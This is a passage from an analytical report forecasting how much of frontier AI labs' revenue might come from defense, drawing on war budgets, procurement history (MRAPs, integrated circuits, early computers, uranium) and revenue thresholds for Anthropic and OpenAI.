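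The same decision would hurt Palantir, which gets about 41% of its revenue from the US government, or Anduril, which would lose most of its sales, far more. These companies are less likely to have this particular dispute because they built their businesses around military customers, but they have much more to lose from any other falling-out with an administration.

The ban probably made little difference to AI companies' share of the defense budget. If the Pentagon paid OpenAI or Google for work that Claude had been doing, the money still went to an AI vendor. A forecast of a single lab's defense revenue should allow for a sudden drop to zero, but a forecast of the total for all AI vendors can mostly ignore which lab is in favor, unless a ban delays the work or lets the remaining vendors charge more.

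## Do wars raise the share that goes to AI companies?

Wars reliably raise defense spending, but they don't reliably raise the share that goes to AI companies. Most of the extra money in a war's first year pays for missiles, fuel, repairs and forces in the field. The 2026 war with Iran had cost the Pentagon about $30 billion by the end of June, and probably less than 2% of that was for cybersecurity, autonomy or drones. The administration's war funding request included far more for those areas, but nearly all of that money was for programs the Pentagon wanted regardless of the war.

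AI vendors probably receive 0.5% to 1% of the US defense budget. A war raises that share only if AI vendors get more than about 1 cent of each additional dollar. If a war adds $100 billion to the budget and AI vendors receive $500 million of it, their revenue rises but their share stays flat or falls.

### How war money reaches contractors

The regular budget pays for troops, ships and aircraft whether or not they are fighting. A war adds costs, which the Pentagon can cover in several ways. The largest source of funding is usually a supplemental appropriation, a law that adds money after Congress has passed the year's budget. In late March 2003, President Bush asked for money for the invasion of Iraq, and Congress passed a supplemental within a month.

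The Pentagon can also move money between programs, which budget officials call reprogramming. Larger transfers need approval from congressional committees, and some money can't move at all without a new law. The July 2025 reconciliation law gave the Pentagon about $150 billion, but it didn't include authority to transfer the money to other uses, according to CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?*

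Until Congress approves new money, the military services pay for a war from their existing budgets. In May 2026 the Pentagon was covering the Iran war from its annual operating budget, and military leaders warned that they might have to cut training, according to the Washington Examiner's *Military leaders say Iran war costs could lead to cuts* (2026). Offices buy many of their software subscriptions from the same kind of account, so war costs can compete with AI purchases for money in the meantime.

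Commanders can also request urgent purchases, which skip much of the normal process, and the services have to replace the weapons they use. Replacement favors missile makers, because a ship needs a new interceptor for each one it fires. Targeting software isn't used up, so its vendor earns more only if the military adds users or pays by usage. Attack drones are more like missiles, because each one flies only once.

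### Iraq, Afghanistan and the MRAP

War funding for Iraq and Afghanistan peaked at about $187 billion in fiscal 2008, or 28% of the Pentagon's budget. By fiscal 2015 it had fallen to about $63 billion.

Drones' share of the Pentagon's budget rose from about 0.1% in fiscal 2000 to about 0.5% in fiscal 2010. Defense IT spending also grew quickly, but the whole budget grew faster, from about $437 billion in fiscal 2003 to $666 billion in fiscal 2008, so IT's share fell from 6.1% to 5.6%. Drones were unusually useful against insurgents, while office networks and payroll systems were no more useful in a war than before it. Drones were also a new technology that would probably have grown in peacetime.

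The best-known example of fast wartime buying is the Mine-Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle, or MRAP, a heavy truck with a V-shaped hull that deflects explosions from below. Roadside bombs were the leading cause of death for US troops in Iraq, and in May 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the MRAP the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. That summer the Pentagon asked Congress to let it move about $1.2 billion from other programs, and Congress provided roughly $17 billion for fiscal 2008. By the end of 2007 manufacturers were delivering more than 1,000 vehicles a month. The Pentagon eventually bought about 27,000 for more than $40 billion.

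An AI vendor would normally wait about four years for orders of that size. The MRAP took months because several companies already had working designs, supplemental bills provided the money outside the normal budget cycle, and the defense secretary followed the program personally.

The orders ended almost as quickly, and production was over by about 2012. The military then scrapped some 2,000 MRAPs in Afghanistan and gave hundreds to American police departments. Sales at Force Protection, a small South Carolina company that made some of the first MRAPs, rose from about $50 million in 2005 to $1.3 billion in 2008. A 2007 forecast of continued growth would have been right for about a year, because sales had halved by 2010. General Dynamics bought the company in 2011 for about $360 million, less than a third of its 2008 sales.

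### What the war with Iran cost

The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began in February 2026. A ceasefire followed 39 days of heavy combat, but fighting resumed in the summer. CSIS estimated in June that the war had cost between $34 billion and $42 billion. Munitions accounted for $26.1 billion, damage to bases for $4.0 billion to $9.4 billion, equipment losses (mostly aircraft) for $1.8 billion to $3.5 billion, and the Pentagon's higher fuel bill for $1.4 billion. None of these categories is for software.

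*Officer Ousters, a Cash Crunch and Iran Attacks* (Gould, 2026) reports a later American Enterprise Institute estimate of more than $42 billion, including $15 billion for missile interceptors. The Pentagon's own figure in May was $29 billion, which *Epic Fury's Epic Cost* (Gordon, 2026) notes was not yet comprehensive.

The daily cost of the Iran war fell sharply within two weeks. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* put the total at $11.3 billion after six days and $16.5 billion after twelve, so the daily average fell from about $1.9 billion in the first six days to $0.9 billion in the next six. It fell because Iran was launching fewer missiles and US aircraft could fly close enough to use guided bombs that cost about $100,000 instead of $2.6 million cruise missiles. One public tracker extended an early figure of $1 billion a day and reached $113 billion, nearly three times CSIS's estimate.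 A forecast that extends a vendor's first few weeks of wartime orders could overestimate its sales in the same way.

### What the administration asked for

Early in the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth acknowledged that the supplemental request could reach $200 billion, according to Defense Daily. But the request that the White House sent on June 24 included $67.1 billion for the Pentagon.

The table lists every Pentagon item in the Office of Management and Budget's *Letter to the Honorable Mike Johnson* (2026). The last column shows how much of each item CSIS's *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026) attributes to that year's wars, mainly the one with Iran.

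| Item | Requested | Attributed to war |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions | $21.0 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Operational costs | $17.3 billion | $17.3 billion |
| Other classified programs | $12.1 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Cybersecurity and autonomy | $5.1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Satellites for tracking aircraft and relaying data | $4.0 billion | none |
| Drones | $2.4 billion | none |
| Readiness | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
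| Fuel | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Administration priorities | $1.2 billion | none |
| National Guard | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Total | $67.1 billion | $30.0 billion |

CSIS calls its split partly guesswork, because the letter gives one line per item, and CSIS chose the amounts to match the $30 billion figure that the budget director, Russell Vought, gave Congress. Still, cybersecurity, autonomy and drones make up 1.7% of the war costs and 19% of everything else in the request, a difference too large to come from rounding.

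CSIS concludes that the Pentagon's judgments about future conflicts shaped the request more than the war did. The drone money, for example, doesn't appear to be meant to replace the 25 MQ-9 Reapers that US forces lost.

The next table shows how the request could change AI vendors' share of the Pentagon's $1.01 trillion for fiscal 2026. It starts from a share of 0.75%, the middle of the current range, and assumes that AI vendors would receive all the money for cybersecurity, autonomy and drones.

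| Money added | Total budget | Paid to AI vendors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,010 billion | $7.6 billion | 0.75% |
| War costs only | $1,040 billion | $8.1 billion | 0.78% |
| Whole request | $1,077 billion | $15.1 billion | 1.40% |

The last row is far too generous, because much of that money would go to cybersecurity firms, established aircraft makers and the government's own staff. If AI vendors received a third of it, their share would be 0.94%. The war costs alone leave the share almost unchanged even under the generous assumption.

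SpaceX could gain the most among companies that own a frontier lab, though not because of AI. The Space Force had recently chosen it for both satellite programs in the $4 billion item, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump’s budget supplemental would secure billions for munitions, emerging defense tech* (2026). Funding plans for both programs also included billions from the reconciliation bill that never passed.

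That overlap creates a risk of counting money twice. Hegseth told senators in July that the supplemental was part of the administration's $1.5 trillion request for fiscal 2027, not an addition to it (Olay, 2026, *Hegseth, Caine testify in support of supplemental budget request*). The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) says the letter has too little detail to tell which items duplicate the 2027 request, and names DAWG among the programs to check.

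### What Congress has provided

By early December, more than five months after the request, Congress had not passed it. In July, House Republicans narrowly advanced a $95 billion package for the war and other priorities, according to Ynet's *House Republicans pass $95 billion Iran war budget package* (2026), but the package stalled. The stopgap law in September added nothing for the war. On December 2, war funding was still holding up a deal to keep the government open, according to Political Wire's *Senators Get Serious On Iran War Curbs* (2026).

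Congress paid for the invasion of Iraq within weeks. A forecast for 2026 that assumed the same speed would have included tens of billions of dollars that still hadn't arrived nine months into the war. The main difference is political. Congress never authorized this war, many Democrats oppose it, and a supplemental funding bill normally needs some Democratic votes in the Senate. A war that both parties supported would probably get funding much faster.

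The Senate's draft of the regular 2027 defense bill is the best evidence of what lawmakers want to buy after months of fighting. It includes $47.2 billion in additional money for munitions, nearly eight times the $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans also list $32 billion for more interceptors, which probably overlaps with the munitions total, and $1.7 billion for an expected fuel shortfall. Under the same heading as the interceptors, the draft adds $170 million for software that connects air and missile defenses, about 0.5% of the interceptor amount. Some of that software may not use AI.

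The eight-to-one ratio doesn't prove that the war took money from AI. DAWG, which gets about half of the drone money, would receive many times its 2026 budget under the draft, so drone spending is growing from a very small base. AI vendors can also earn some of the munitions money. The draft includes $1.9 billion for weapons from new entrants, including low-cost cruise missiles. Anduril makes one, the Barracuda-500, which Cushman's *Pentagon Budget 2026* cites as an example of the type Congress wanted to fund in 2025.

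### Does a war speed up AI or crowd it out?

The case that war speeds up adoption rests mostly on Palantir and its Maven targeting software. The Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent program weeks into the war. In August, while the armed forces were short of cash and commanders were warning about training cuts, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered funding of up to $243.9 million for Palantir's work. His order is good evidence against the idea that software is the first thing to lose funding in a war.

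But $243.9 million is only 0.02% of the Pentagon's budget, and most of the other evidence for faster adoption predates the war. The increase in Maven's contract ceiling and the new rules for buying software date from the spring of 2025, and that July's reconciliation law included $15 billion for low-cost weapons, AI and related work. Before the war began, the administration had also completed its fiscal 2027 request, which includes large sums for drones and AI computing. Competition with China explains these increases better than Iran does.

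The case for crowding out is stronger in the near term, because the missile shortage will outlast the fighting. The Payne Institute's *Iran War Supplemental* (2026) reports that US forces used roughly 40% of their THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, and that replacing them will take three to eight years even at faster production rates. The Army expected only 172 new Patriot missiles in fiscal 2026, against a prewar stock of about 2,000. Senate appropriators' preference for missiles over drones is consistent with crowding out, but they would probably have favored missiles even without the war, because stocks were already low.

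Based on these figures, I expect a war of this size to change AI vendors' share of the budget by no more than about 0.2 percentage points, with most of any new money going to missiles for the first two or three years. Individual vendors could see much larger changes, as Force Protection did. Drone makers are the most likely to see a surge, because a war uses up their products.

### Europe since 2022

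Europe's rearmament is a different test because most of the countries spending more are not fighting. Defense spending by EU members rose 60% before adjusting for inflation, from about €214 billion in 2021 to about €343 billion in 2024. Equipment and research grew from about 24% of the total to about 31%. European governments had more room than the Pentagon to buy new technology because they didn't have to pay for a campaign of their own.

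Some of the money has reached AI vendors. Helsing won work in 2023 on AI for the electronic warfare version of Germany's Eurofighter jet, and has since taken orders for about 10,000 attack drones for Ukraine. In early 2026 the German parliament approved first orders for attack drones from Helsing and another startup, Stark, worth a total of a little over €500 million. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025 after a procurement process of only about six months, but didn't publish the price.

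These sums are still small compared with purchases of older kinds of weapons. If Germany paid for all the Helsing and Stark drones in one year, the cost would be about 0.5% of its roughly €108 billion defense budget for 2026. Germany agreed to pay several times as much for Arrow 3, an Israeli missile defense system. Helsing raised €600 million from investors in June 2025, more than its part of the German drone order, so investors were funding its growth ahead of sales.

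The share of European defense spending that goes to AI companies has almost certainly risen since Russia invaded Ukraine, when Helsing, founded in 2021, had almost no defense revenue. But AI also improved greatly in those years, so the war may not explain all of the rise. Ukraine is the clearest case of a war changing what an army buys. Its army bought more than a million drones a year, but even there human pilots flew nearly all of them.

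### What a war with China might change

A long war with China would probably begin with an even worse shortage of missiles. In war games that CSIS published in 2023, US forces usually ran out of long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week. The Pentagon would pay very high prices for more, so the AI share would likely fall at first.

The share could rise later for two reasons. Missile factories take years to expand, while many smaller companies can build cheap drones, so money that missile makers couldn't use might go to drone makers. Heavy jamming would make autonomy more valuable, because a drone that loses its radio link needs software to finish its mission. Replicator's missed deadline suggests that neither effect would come quickly.

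In a war with China, the total defense budget would also matter more than in the Iran war. The Senate draft comes to 3.22% of US economic output, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. During the Korean War, defense spending rose from about 5% of output to 14%. If a war with China raised defense spending to 6%, the budget would grow by more than $900 billion a year, and AI vendors would need about $7 billion a year in new military sales to keep a 0.75% share.

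Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a blockade or invasion of the island could stop the supply and slow frontier labs' civilian sales. Defense would then make up a larger share of the labs' revenue even if the Pentagon paid them no more than before.

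## When has defense money dominated the market for a new technology?

Defense and space agencies have been the main customers for several new technologies, but usually for less than ten years. The US government bought every integrated circuit sold in 1962. By 1968 its share had fallen to 37%, although its purchases had grown 29-fold. Companies whose main products have no civilian buyers, such as Lockheed Martin, can depend on defense for much longer. In contrast, businesses and consumers were paying for frontier AI before the military was.

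### Integrated circuits, 1962 to 1968

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many transistors and other electronic parts on one piece of material, usually silicon. The figures below come from the economists John Tilton (1971) and Richard Levin (1982), as reprinted in *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a RAND paper on the government's role in the industry.

| Year | Total sales | Bought by the US government | Bought by everyone else | Government share |
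|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | $0 | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | $1 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | $6 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | $22 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | $70 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | $130 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | $197 million | 37% |

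The shares for the first three years are Tilton's estimates. "Government" includes NASA, the CIA and two other civilian agencies, so the military's share was lower, but it is unclear by how much. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) repeats a documentary's claim that NASA was buying 60% of US integrated circuits by the mid-1960s. In 1965 that would have left only 12% of sales for the military and the other agencies, which is hard to reconcile with the Air Force's large missile orders. The 60% may be a share of chips instead of dollars, or a short peak.

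Two government decisions created most of this early demand. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo moon program would use integrated circuits. Shortly afterward the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile. Private buyers were more skeptical. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided against integrated circuits for its new 360 series of computers.

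Price was one obstacle to adopting integrated circuits, many of which cost more than $100 each at first, according to Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965). The military would pay a lot for small, reliable parts because the vacuum tubes they replaced often failed. A 1952 study found that tube problems kept 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. In the late 1950s, the military paid about twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers did.

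The military's orders then helped make chips cheap enough for other buyers. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) cites Tilton's estimate that production costs fell 20% to 30% each time the industry doubled its total output to date. According to FedTech, a chip cost $32 in 1961 and $1.25 in 1971. If each doubling cut prices by 25%, that drop would take about 11 doublings, or a 2,500-fold increase in total output. The government probably paid for most of the early doublings, and commercial customers for most of the later ones.

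### Why the government's share fell

The government bought more integrated circuits every year from 1962 to 1968. Its share of the market still fell because other customers' purchases rose from $1 million in 1963 to $197 million in 1968. Computer makers were the most important of these customers, with 35% of purchases in 1965 and 44% in 1969, according to Mowery. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* dates the first computer built with integrated circuits to 1964, and IBM's first to 1969.

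Even specialists underestimated how fast sales would grow. In January 1967, the trade magazine Electronics (1967) forecast that sales of the main type of integrated circuit would rise 37% that year, from $145 million to $198 million. Tilton's figures, which may cover a slightly different set of products, show growth of 54%.

Mowery also reports a separate set of figures, which put the government's share at 55% in 1965, 36% in 1969 and 10% in 1978. In both sets, the government had lost its majority by 1967, about five years after large-scale buying began. Its 10% share in 1978 was still worth $208 million. Prices in general had nearly doubled since 1968, so after inflation the government was buying about as much as before, while the rest of the market had grown.

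The answer also depends on how broadly a forecaster defines the technology. For all semiconductor devices, including ordinary transistors, the government's share peaked at 48% in 1960 and fell to 12% by 1977. The government dominated the market for the newest product for a few years but never bought most of the industry's output.

Chip companies later became less willing to sell to the military. Slomovic explains that the military wanted chips that could withstand extreme temperatures and radiation, special reliability checks, and a guaranteed supply for as long as a weapon stayed in service. Its orders were also less predictable than commercial ones. The Defense Science Board (1986), an advisory panel, called the Pentagon's purchases "a relatively insignificant factor" for the semiconductor industry.

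### Early computers

The military was even more important to the first computers, but mainly as a source of research money. According to *Military Roots* (Flamm 1988), military officials tried and failed after the Second World War to convince established companies and investment bankers that computers could be profitable, so the Defense Department paid for development itself. By 1950 the government was spending $15 million to $20 million a year on computer research and development. Mowery cites an estimate that federal money covered 59% of the computer research budgets of seven leading companies from 1949 to 1959.

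The largest military project was SAGE, an air-defense network for which IBM supplied more than 50 large computers. The project brought IBM $500 million in revenue, according to MN Computing History's *IBM in the Computer Era*.

Commercial demand arrived sooner than IBM expected. When deciding whether to mass-produce its 650 computer, IBM forecast sales of 250 machines, including 50 to the federal government. The expected federal sales helped persuade IBM to go ahead, but it eventually sold 1,800 machines. By 1966 federal agencies had no more than 10% of the computers installed in the United States.

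That figure counts machines, and the government bought many of the most expensive ones. In 1972 it still accounted for more than 40% of sales in the highest-performance class, but by 1980 its share had fallen to about 13%. Similarly, the Pentagon could be the main customer for AI models that run on classified networks while providing a tiny part of a lab's total revenue.

### SpaceX, Palantir and Lockheed Martin

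Two of today's largest government technology suppliers have also become less dependent on government sales.

| Year | SpaceX: share from US government | Palantir: share from all governments |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | not published | 58.2% |
| 2022 | not published | 56.2% |
| 2023 | 25.2% | 54.9% |
| 2024 | 24.2% | 54.8% |
| 2025 | 20.9% | 53.7% |

The SpaceX shares come from its prospectus, as quoted in Phillips's *One Number From SpaceX's Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business*. The Palantir shares are calculated from revenue figures in Stock Analysis on Net's *Reportable Segments*. Both sets of shares include civilian agencies, so the defense shares are lower.

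Government revenue grew at both SpaceX and Palantir, but their other revenue grew faster. SpaceX's government revenue rose 49%, from about $2.6 billion in 2023 to $3.9 billion in 2025, while its other revenue rose 90%. Palantir's government revenue was 2.7 times as high in 2025 as in 2021, and its commercial revenue was 3.2 times as high. Governments' share of Palantir's revenue peaked in 2021 and had fallen to just under half by the third quarter of 2026.

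SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) recast the earlier accounts to include xAI and X, which lowers the government's share of revenue in all three years. If those two businesses had brought in $3 billion every year, an invented figure, the government's share of the remaining revenue would have been 35% in 2023 and 25% in 2025. The recast figures would then understate both SpaceX's past dependence on the government and how quickly that dependence fell.

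Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* reports that Lockheed Martin gets 92.5% of its revenue from government contracts, and 26% from the F-35 fighter jet alone. Lockheed once sold civilian aircraft too, but its TriStar airliner nearly bankrupted it, and in 1971 it needed a government loan guarantee to survive. Boeing, which kept selling airliners, earned 35.8% of its fiscal 2024 revenue from defense.

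Dubach argues that AI labs will drift toward defense as Lockheed did, but faster. Military contracts last for years, and a supplier is hard to replace once its product is part of a classified system. Those are good reasons to expect labs to keep their military customers, but they don't show that military sales will outgrow civilian ones. Palantir has the same advantages, and governments' share of its revenue has fallen every year since 2021.

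### What makes defense the main customer

These cases can help estimate how long defense dominates a new technology and what causes it. Defense tends to dominate when it buys first, when no cheaper commercial use exists, and when private capital is scarce. The cases can't show how often defense dominates, because they are well known partly for their military origins.

| | Integrated circuits | Early computers | Frontier AI |
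|---|---|---|---|
| Did defense buy first? | Yes, along with NASA | Yes | No |
| Was there a cheaper commercial use? | Not at first | Little before the mid-1950s | Yes |
| Was private capital scarce? | Only without military demand | Yes | No |
| Government's share at its peak | 100% of sales | 59% of leading companies' research | About 1% of revenue or less at OpenAI and Anthropic |

The military had to pay for the first missile guidance chips, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already selling AI models to businesses or consumers when they signed their prototype agreements with the Pentagon in mid-2025. As a result, the military has never been the labs' main customer.

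**Defense money is more likely to dominate when a technology has no cheaper commercial use.** AI chatbots don't meet this condition, because the same chatbot that helps an officer draft a report can help an accountant with few changes. In the early chip industry, the military once paid twice the private price for semiconductor devices, while in 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to the whole federal government for $1. A company charging that little doesn't need the government's money to cover its costs, though it may hope to charge more later.

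Some military uses of AI have no civilian equivalent, such as software that guides a drone after jamming cuts its radio link. A company that sells only such software could stay as dependent on the military as Lockheed is, but such software would be a small part of the business of a lab that also sells general-purpose models.

**Private capital is scarce.** This condition matters less than the other two, as integrated circuits show. Texas Instruments developed its first circuits with its own money, and the hope of military orders was a major reason it did so. Robert Noyce, a co-inventor of the integrated circuit, estimated that $2 million of government research money had led to about $100 million of research spending in total (Noyce, in *Integrated circuits in military equipment*). He was an executive at Fairchild, a major military supplier, so he had a reason to stress the value of government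 support. Still, investors will fund a technology whose only likely customer is the military if they expect the military to buy it.

Capital for frontier AI has been plentiful and doesn't depend on military orders. In 2025 SpaceX raised a net $26.4 billion from investors and lenders, nearly seven times its revenue from the US government. That total includes xAI's fundraising, but some of it pays for rockets and satellites. In June 2026 SpaceX planned to sell another $75 billion of shares.

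This is also the condition that could change fastest. Investors can stop funding a lab within months, while its civilian customers would take longer to leave. Dubach noted that labs were still losing billions of dollars a year, which makes steady government income attractive. To show how large that income could be, Dubach compared the Pentagon's $13.4 billion request for AI and autonomy in fiscal 2026 with Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $14 billion in February. By the end of October, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $80 billion, about six times the Pentagon's request.

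Companies with large commercial markets can also turn down military work. Intel refused to join the Pentagon's main chip research program in the 1980s, and other companies stayed out because they feared security restrictions on their products. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026 for a different reason, but it too could afford to lose the sales. SpaceX warned investors that it might prioritize its plans for orbital data centers over new government work, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*.

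### Could the government return as the main buyer?

A government can take over a technology that began in the private sector if it decides that national security depends on it. The clearest example is nuclear technology. In the 1930s, companies sold uranium mainly for coloring glass and ceramics, and hospitals used radium to treat cancer. Then scientists discovered fission, and the US government spent about $2 billion building the atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb or reactor. Companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954, and the government remained the main buyer of American uranium well into the 1960s.

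In 1938 the government was a minor customer for uranium. Within eight years, a war and a new law had made it the owner of the industry's most important product. A forecaster could not have predicted this by extrapolating uranium sales from 1938.

Government purchases might also have made up most of the transistor market for decades if the military had asked for the device to be kept secret. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947. It feared that the military would classify the device and limit it to military uses, so it told the armed services only about a week before the public announcement in 1948. The military did not ask for secrecy, so civilian companies were free to build a market that later overtook military demand.

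Nuclear technology is an imperfect guide to AI. The civilian uranium business was tiny when the government took over, so few companies or customers lost anything. OpenAI alone had annualized sales of more than $40 billion in August 2026, mostly to private customers who would object to losing access. The government also built its own nuclear plants, but Congress has provided little or none of the $46 billion for the closest AI equivalent, the Pentagon's "AI Arsenal" plan to build its own data centers.

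Semiconductors in the 1980s are a closer match to AI, because they were already a large civilian industry when officials came to see them as strategic. In its 1986 report, the Defense Science Board called Pentagon purchases insignificant but concluded that a healthy US chip industry was critical to the country. The government responded mostly with research money. Its Very High Speed Integrated Circuits program, which began in 1980, cost nearly $900 million over ten years instead of the planned $200 million over six. Slomovic reported in 1988 that the program had met its early technical goals, but only one aircraft was using the new chips. Mowery concludes that the program failed to meet its objectives.

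From 1987 the government paid half of the $200 million annual budget of Sematech, a research partnership of US chip companies. In 1990 the National Security Agency opened its own chip plant, which a private company ran, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy* (2025). Military buyers accounted for less than 10% of US integrated circuit sales by the 1990s, so these efforts did not make the government a major customer again.

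If officials treat frontier AI as they treated chips, labs could receive more research contracts and run special facilities for the military while still earning nearly all their revenue from civilian customers. But a law like the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 could suddenly make the government a lab's main customer or its owner, so a forecast based on sales trends has to estimate that risk separately.

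## How likely is defense revenue to dominate the financing of frontier AI labs?

Anthropic and OpenAI will probably still get less than 1% of their revenue from defense in 2030. At Anthropic's current sales, reaching 10% would take about $7.6 billion a year, roughly what the Pentagon now pays all AI vendors combined. Defense money could become dominant if the government took over a lab or lent it enormous sums. A small lab with few other customers could also come to depend on a single defense contract.

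### How much defense revenue would a lab need?

Call a lab's defense revenue D and its revenue from everyone else C. The defense share of its revenue, s, is D ÷ (C + D). Solving for D gives the amount the lab needs to reach a given share:

D = s × C ÷ (1 − s)

For defense to make up 10% of its revenue, a lab needs one dollar from defense for every nine from other customers. At 25% it needs one for every three, and at 50% it needs as much from defense as from all other customers combined.

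Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $50 billion in September, and Fortune reported that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November. The table treats all of this as non-defense revenue, which makes little difference because defense now provides so little of it.

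| Defense share of revenue | Anthropic needs | Share of Pentagon's $1.01 trillion | OpenAI needs | Share of Pentagon's $1.01 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.6 billion | 0.7% | $5.6 billion | 0.6% |
| 25% | $22.7 billion | 2.2% | $16.7 billion | 1.7% |
| 50% | $68 billion | 6.7% | $50 billion | 5.0% |

Bringing both companies to 50% would cost $118 billion a year. That is 70% of what Congress provided for all military procurement in fiscal 2026, including ships, aircraft and missiles.

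These amounts also grow with the labs' other sales. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). That raised the defense revenue it would need for a 10% share from about $5.1 billion a year to $7.5 billion. The increase is about 15 times the $150 million that an Anthropic executive had expected from Pentagon contracts in 2026. By October 31, Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*), which raised the threshold to $9 billion.

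Counting revenue differently could lower the thresholds somewhat. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, including the provider's cut. Rolfes (2026), an analyst at the market-data firm PitchBook, estimated in June that removing those cuts and any sales to Amazon and Google would leave $25 billion to $35 billion of Anthropic's $47 billion run rate. If the same proportions held in the third quarter, Anthropic would need $4.0 billion to $5.6 billion from defense to reach 10% of the remaining revenue.

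### Counting the money that investors provide

Labs also pay their bills with investors' money, and in 2026 Anthropic raised about four times as much as it earned:

| Source of money, 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Share sale in February | about $30 billion |
| Share sale in May | $65 billion |
| Initial public offering in November | $91.6 billion |
| Shares sold to seven technology companies in November | $26.0 billion |
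| Revenue, projected for the full year | about $50 billion |
| Total | about $263 billion |

The February figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*, and the figures for the other share sales come from Anthropic (2026). The Pentagon would have had to add $29 billion to provide 10% of Anthropic's income that year, $88 billion to provide 25%, and $263 billion, or about a quarter of its budget, to provide 50%.

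OpenAI announced a $122 billion fundraising round in March. If it received all of that money in a year when it also earned $50 billion, defense would need to provide another $19 billion to make up 10% of the total, or another $172 billion to make up half.

An initial public offering happens only once, so 2026 exaggerates the usual role of investors. In a year when a lab raised no capital, the thresholds would be the same as for revenue alone. Private capital can make defense's share of a lab's financing smaller than its share of revenue, but only capital from the government itself could make it larger.

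### What could the Pentagon pay one lab?

A request becomes a lab's revenue in several steps, and only a fraction of the money gets through each one:

defense revenue = request × fraction appropriated × fraction obligated × fraction to AI vendors × fraction to one lab

The table applies this to the fiscal 2027 request.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon request | $1.45 trillion | $1.45 trillion | $1.45 trillion |
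| Fraction that Congress appropriates | 69% | 74% | 80% |
| Fraction obligated within a year | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Fraction to AI vendors | 0.3% | 0.75% | 1.4% |
| Fraction of that to one lab | 0.2% | 2% | 4.6% |
| Defense revenue for one lab | $3 million | $120 million | $750 million |
| Compared with Anthropic's $68 billion | 0.004% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The fractions come from the budget and contract records:

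- **Appropriated.** The low case uses Senator Chris Coons's expectation of about $1 trillion, and the middle case uses the Senate draft. The high case assumes that Congress approves the $1.1 trillion in regular money plus the $60 billion of one-time money in the House's budget resolution.
- **Obligated.** The Pentagon committed about half of the 2025 reconciliation money in its first year. At the other extreme, money left over from earlier years can fully replace whatever the Pentagon doesn't commit this year. The middle case is halfway between.
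- **To AI vendors.** These are the low, central and high estimates of today's budget share.
- **To one lab.** The low case is OpenAI's $5.5 million in recorded obligations, divided by the low estimate for all AI vendors. The middle case is Anthropic's expected $150 million, divided by the central estimate. The high case gives OpenAI half of its $200 million ceiling each year, plus list price for 3 million chatbot licenses.

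The budget share already reflects some delay in spending, so the low and middle cases probably discount for delay twice. Removing the second discount would double the low result to about $6 million and raise the middle one to about $160 million.

A lab's fraction of the AI money is by far the largest source of uncertainty. It varies by a factor of 23 between the low and high cases, while the fraction that Congress appropriates varies by a factor of only 1.2. Learning what the Pentagon pays for GenAI.mil, its chatbot portal, would therefore improve a forecast of OpenAI's defense revenue much more than knowing the final fiscal 2027 budget, which would hardly help.

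Even in the high case, Anthropic's defense revenue would be a tenth of what it needs for a 10% share. All AI vendors together would receive $16.2 billion in that case, and Anthropic would have to take almost half of it to reach that share.

### How large will the labs be in 2030?

Published forecasts of Anthropic's revenue in 2030 range from $150 billion to $685 billion.

| Company | Forecast by | Date | Revenue |
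|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Goldman Sachs | November 2026 | $136 billion in 2027, $442 billion in 2029, about $685 billion in 2030 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, as reported by Reuters | August 2026 | $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028 |
| Anthropic | Rolfes, pessimistic case | June 2026 | $150 billion to $200 billion in 2030 |
| Anthropic | Rolfes, base case | June 2026 | $250 billion to $350 billion in 2030 |
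| Anthropic | Rolfes, optimistic case | June 2026 | $400 billion to $500 billion in 2030 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI, according to investors | April 2025 | $129 billion in 2029 |
| OpenAI | Unverified projections | December 2026 | $105 billion by 2027 |

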